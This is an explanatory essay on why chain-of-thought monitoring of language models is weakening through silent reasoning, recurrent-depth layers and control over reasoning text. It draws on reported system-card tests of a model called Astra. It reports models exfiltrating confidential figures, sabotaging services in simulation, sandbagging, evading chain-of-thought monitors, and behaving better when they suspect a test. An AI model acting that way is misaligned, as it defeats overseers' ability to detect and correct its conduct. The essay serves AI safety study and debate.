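Training can make a chain of thought more informative only if the model still reasons in it. The argument from necessity and the case for chain of thought as a problem-solving tool both depend on the assumption that hard tasks require written steps, but neither includes a threshold for how hard a task must be. Newer models solve some problems without the written steps their predecessors needed, roughly as Oliver Habryka predicted in 2023.

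### How a model learns to skip the notes

A model that learns a more parallel method for a problem, as it can for long addition, may no longer need to write the steps down, because fewer of them depend on earlier ones. A model may also remember something it once had to derive. An early version of the login agent might have to write that the test fails after an hour, that the credential lasts 3600 seconds, and that these are the same length of time. A later version that has seen thousands of expired credentials in training may go straight from the failing test to the right line of auth.py.

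Much of this ability seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Developers track progress at this stage with a measure called perplexity, usually by its logarithm:

> log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower scores mean better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, GPT-4's average uncertainty was about equal to that of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to that of a choice among 2.1.

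Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists as one of its weaknesses that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower it. The model has to predict each token directly from the text before it, without writing out any reasoning first. People often write down a result without the working, such as the total at the bottom of an itemized bill, and a model can predict that total reliably only by doing the sum internally. Getting better at prediction therefore partly means getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that fits this. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining tend to be better at working without a chain of thought once training is complete.

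The recent history of OpenAI's models may have made written reasoning look more permanent than it is. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, so models became more capable mostly by writing longer reasoning that people could read. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3 and has improved a great deal since. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data.

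### Testing a model that can't take notes

To find out what a model can do without written reasoning, testers switch off its chain of thought. The model can still write out its reasoning in its answer or tool calls, so testers also use tasks that require an immediate answer, such as a single number.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can manage, measured by how long the task takes a person. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought may be about ten times as long as that of earlier models.

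The newsletter Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean Astra succeeded 8.6 times as often. If Fable solved 20% of a set of problems, its odds would be 0.25. Astra's would be 2.15, which is a success rate of about 68%.

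OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning. But Astra sometimes leaves its chain of thought empty anyway, and it does this more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes at each stage of a model's development. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its reasoning text says when told to. Models struggled with such control in March 2026 and now manage it far more easily.

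Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up.

The researchers warn that both proxies are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, so a monitor can still read it. And according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarized the study, models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at evading monitors. The study's forecast is therefore weaker evidence than a direct measurement of how often monitors miss misbehavior. Its finding about perplexity is still bad news for oversight, because lowering perplexity is the aim of pretraining. Developers can stop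 grading chains of thought and lose little, but if they stopped improving prediction, they would give up one of the main ways to build a better model.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) writes that chain-of-thought monitoring is still critical for studying models like Astra, but that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". The essay gives three causes: silent reasoning, control over the reasoning text, and the way agents now mix their reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning that developers want to leave unsupervised. This third cause would remain even if pretraining stopped improving, because it comes from using models as agents.

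Pachocki's account is somewhat more credible because it goes against OpenAI's interest. The company had made chain-of-thought monitoring its main way of checking whether its models still behave well in new situations. It hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to train that reasoning to look better.

### Using the same layers twice

Recurrent depth is the architectural change that has caused the most argument. It feeds the output of a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model reuses some of its layers before it writes anything. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model that runs through its layers twice and reasons nearly as well as a 200-layer model. The looped model does about as much calculation per token but keeps half as many layers in memory.

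Astra reportedly uses this method in part of its network. Fortune (2026) reported safety experts' alarm that the method would hasten the day when people can no longer monitor agents' reasoning. It also noted that many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced models, which gives a company a reason to want the method.

A rough calculation shows what looping can and can't do to the written text. The longest series of dependent steps in a chain of thought is at most about

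> number of tokens written × layers passed through per token

A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 steps in a row. If it used each layer twice, it could reach the same total in 500 tokens. Doubling the depth could, at best, halve the text a model needs. The model would still need to write text for a task that takes far more steps than it can carry out between one token and the next.

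In September, Pachocki replied to the critics that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was also skeptical of the alarm. He pointed out that reusing layers doesn't suppress a chain of thought, and that a developer would get the same effect by building a bigger model. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models and not to changes in architecture. Korbak was lead author on the 2025 paper that set out the argument from necessity.

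If they are right, the problem is harder to fix, because a developer could take the loops out of a model but the better-trained layers would remain. Doubling the depth doesn't easily explain a time horizon that may have grown tenfold, so Astra has probably learned to do much more with each pass. But the claim that architecture played no part is probably too strong, since OpenAI's own study found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning.

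Pachocki's reply also describes only how OpenAI runs its models now. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, observed that the reply is consistent with Astra having a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. Researchers have built experimental models with such a dial, which can get better answers by running their looped layers more times in use. The post asks OpenAI to disclose whether Astra could run at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether its ability to reason silently is above the trend for earlier models.

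The number of passes per token may also understate how many hidden steps a model can chain together. Some looped designs store the results of late passes where early passes on the next token can read them directly, which an ordinary transformer doesn't allow. The chain could then grow with every token, even if the tokens were meaningless filler. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way.

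### What Astra's monitors lost

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. It tested monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. The gap was especially wide at medium reasoning effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more.

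Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, but only part of this was a real improvement. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily. Monitors that also saw the reasoning generally did worse on Astra, so its clearer actions didn't make up for the information its reasoning no longer contained.

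How much a monitor needs written reasoning depends on the kind of misbehavior. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognize many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. When researchers told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's services in a simulation, it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions. Sandbagging is much harder to detect from actions alone, because a deliberately bad result can look exactly like an honest failure.

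Astra also doesn't seem able to hide the written reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. This supports the argument from necessity, and OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to misbehavior that requires no chain of thought. But the range of such misbehavior grows whenever a model learns to do more without written reasoning. The next version continued the trend. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

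OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times. However, the monitor judged the models by their chains of thought, so part of the improvement could be misbehavior that it no longer detected. Tests that score actions avoid this problem. In one, researchers placed a forbidden target beside extremely hard cybersecurity tasks. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in at least some situations, although a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and Astra mentioned this suspicion in its reasoning more often than Sol did.

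### Preserving the text by commitment

One response is for developers to promise not to make their models' reasoning harder to monitor. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, argue that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. Balesni said the three had been pressing inside OpenAI for industry-wide commitments. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. It says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

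OpenAI has made a weaker promise of its own. Its system card says the company won't accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. As Gizmodo noted, the card doesn't say what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

In November Pachocki made a more specific proposal, that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. Free Press Journal's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Perplexity is a plausible basis for a limit because it seems to drive silent reasoning and developers already measure it. But scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's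 only because it used the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test set. A limit on perplexity alone would also leave developers free to increase silent reasoning by changing the architecture. This is why it would be useful, with or without a limit, for every leading lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a chain of thought, as draganover has requested.

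Architecture needs its own measure. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes counting how many dependent steps a model can take between points where its computation passes through natural language. Adding loops to the architecture would raise this number. By design, the measure does not cover whether later training has made the text unreadable, so a company could keep a low score while its models wrote gibberish. A rule would therefore have to combine the measure with tests of the text itself. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose such tests and to give outside researchers access to chains of thought, which would make it harder for a company to be the sole judge of its own compliance.

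### Designs that keep more reasoning in words

Developers could also build models that have to write more. They could use a network with fewer layers, as Tamera Lanham suggested, or a smaller model that reasons for longer, but either choice would incur the monitorability tax. Recurrent depth, by contrast, is attractive because it gets more out of a model for less money. If only one company chose the shallower design, its product would be slower or more expensive than its competitors', so this response probably depends on the first one.

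OpenAI is also looking for ways to train models to be monitorable without teaching them to conceal anything, and Anwar and colleagues offer one such method. But their reward provides no useful signal when the model would produce the same output whatever reasoning it wrote, and this will happen on more tasks as models improve. Training of this kind can improve the written reasoning a model uses, but it can't by itself make the model need to reason in writing.

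### Reading internal states instead

If the reasoning moves into the network, a monitor could still read it there. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations, the values the network computes as it runs. Pachocki thinks combining this with chain-of-thought monitoring is promising, by training monitors at scale with direct access to the network's internals. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the interpretability company Goodfire will analyze what happens inside OpenAI's models, while Apollo Research will assess, among other things, whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable.

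Unlike the other two approaches, this one would work on plans that a model never puts into words, but it is also the least developed. Understanding AI judges that research on the internal workings of models has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising behavior. People and other models can already read a chain of thought, whereas researchers have to learn to translate activations and then check the translation without a reliable record of what the model was thinking. Li and colleagues ran into this difficulty even with a much smaller model and a simple hint.

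A monitor that could read activations well would reduce the need to train models to explain themselves for oversight. Until one exists, overseers who give up readable reasoning will have to rely on models' actions to monitor them.

### Planning with fewer words

Training an agent to write out its reasoning helps it plan only when the plan has too many dependent steps to work out while computing a single token. As agents do more of their planning without writing it out, this training improves their planning less, and overseers learn less from the agents' written reasoning.

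Written reasoning probably won't lose its value to agents and to overseers at the same pace. People keep giving agents harder work, and the hardest tasks will still take more reasoning than a model can do in a single pass, so agents will likely keep some use for notes. But the planning needed for a given act of misconduct, such as slipping a flaw past a particular code reviewer, stays about the same from one year's model to the next. Once a model can do that planning without writing it down, its notes may contain only the legitimate part of the job. Agents could then still benefit greatly from written reasoning on their hardest tasks after overseers have lost the ability to catch many harmful plans by reading it.

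When an agent can plan a task silently, whatever it writes becomes more like an explanation than a chain of thought. Suppose a future login agent responds to a failing test by making a credential last a day, without writing any reasoning. A developer could train it to add a sentence about the shortcut. That sentence would not help the agent make the repair, and a reviewer would have to check it against the edited file.
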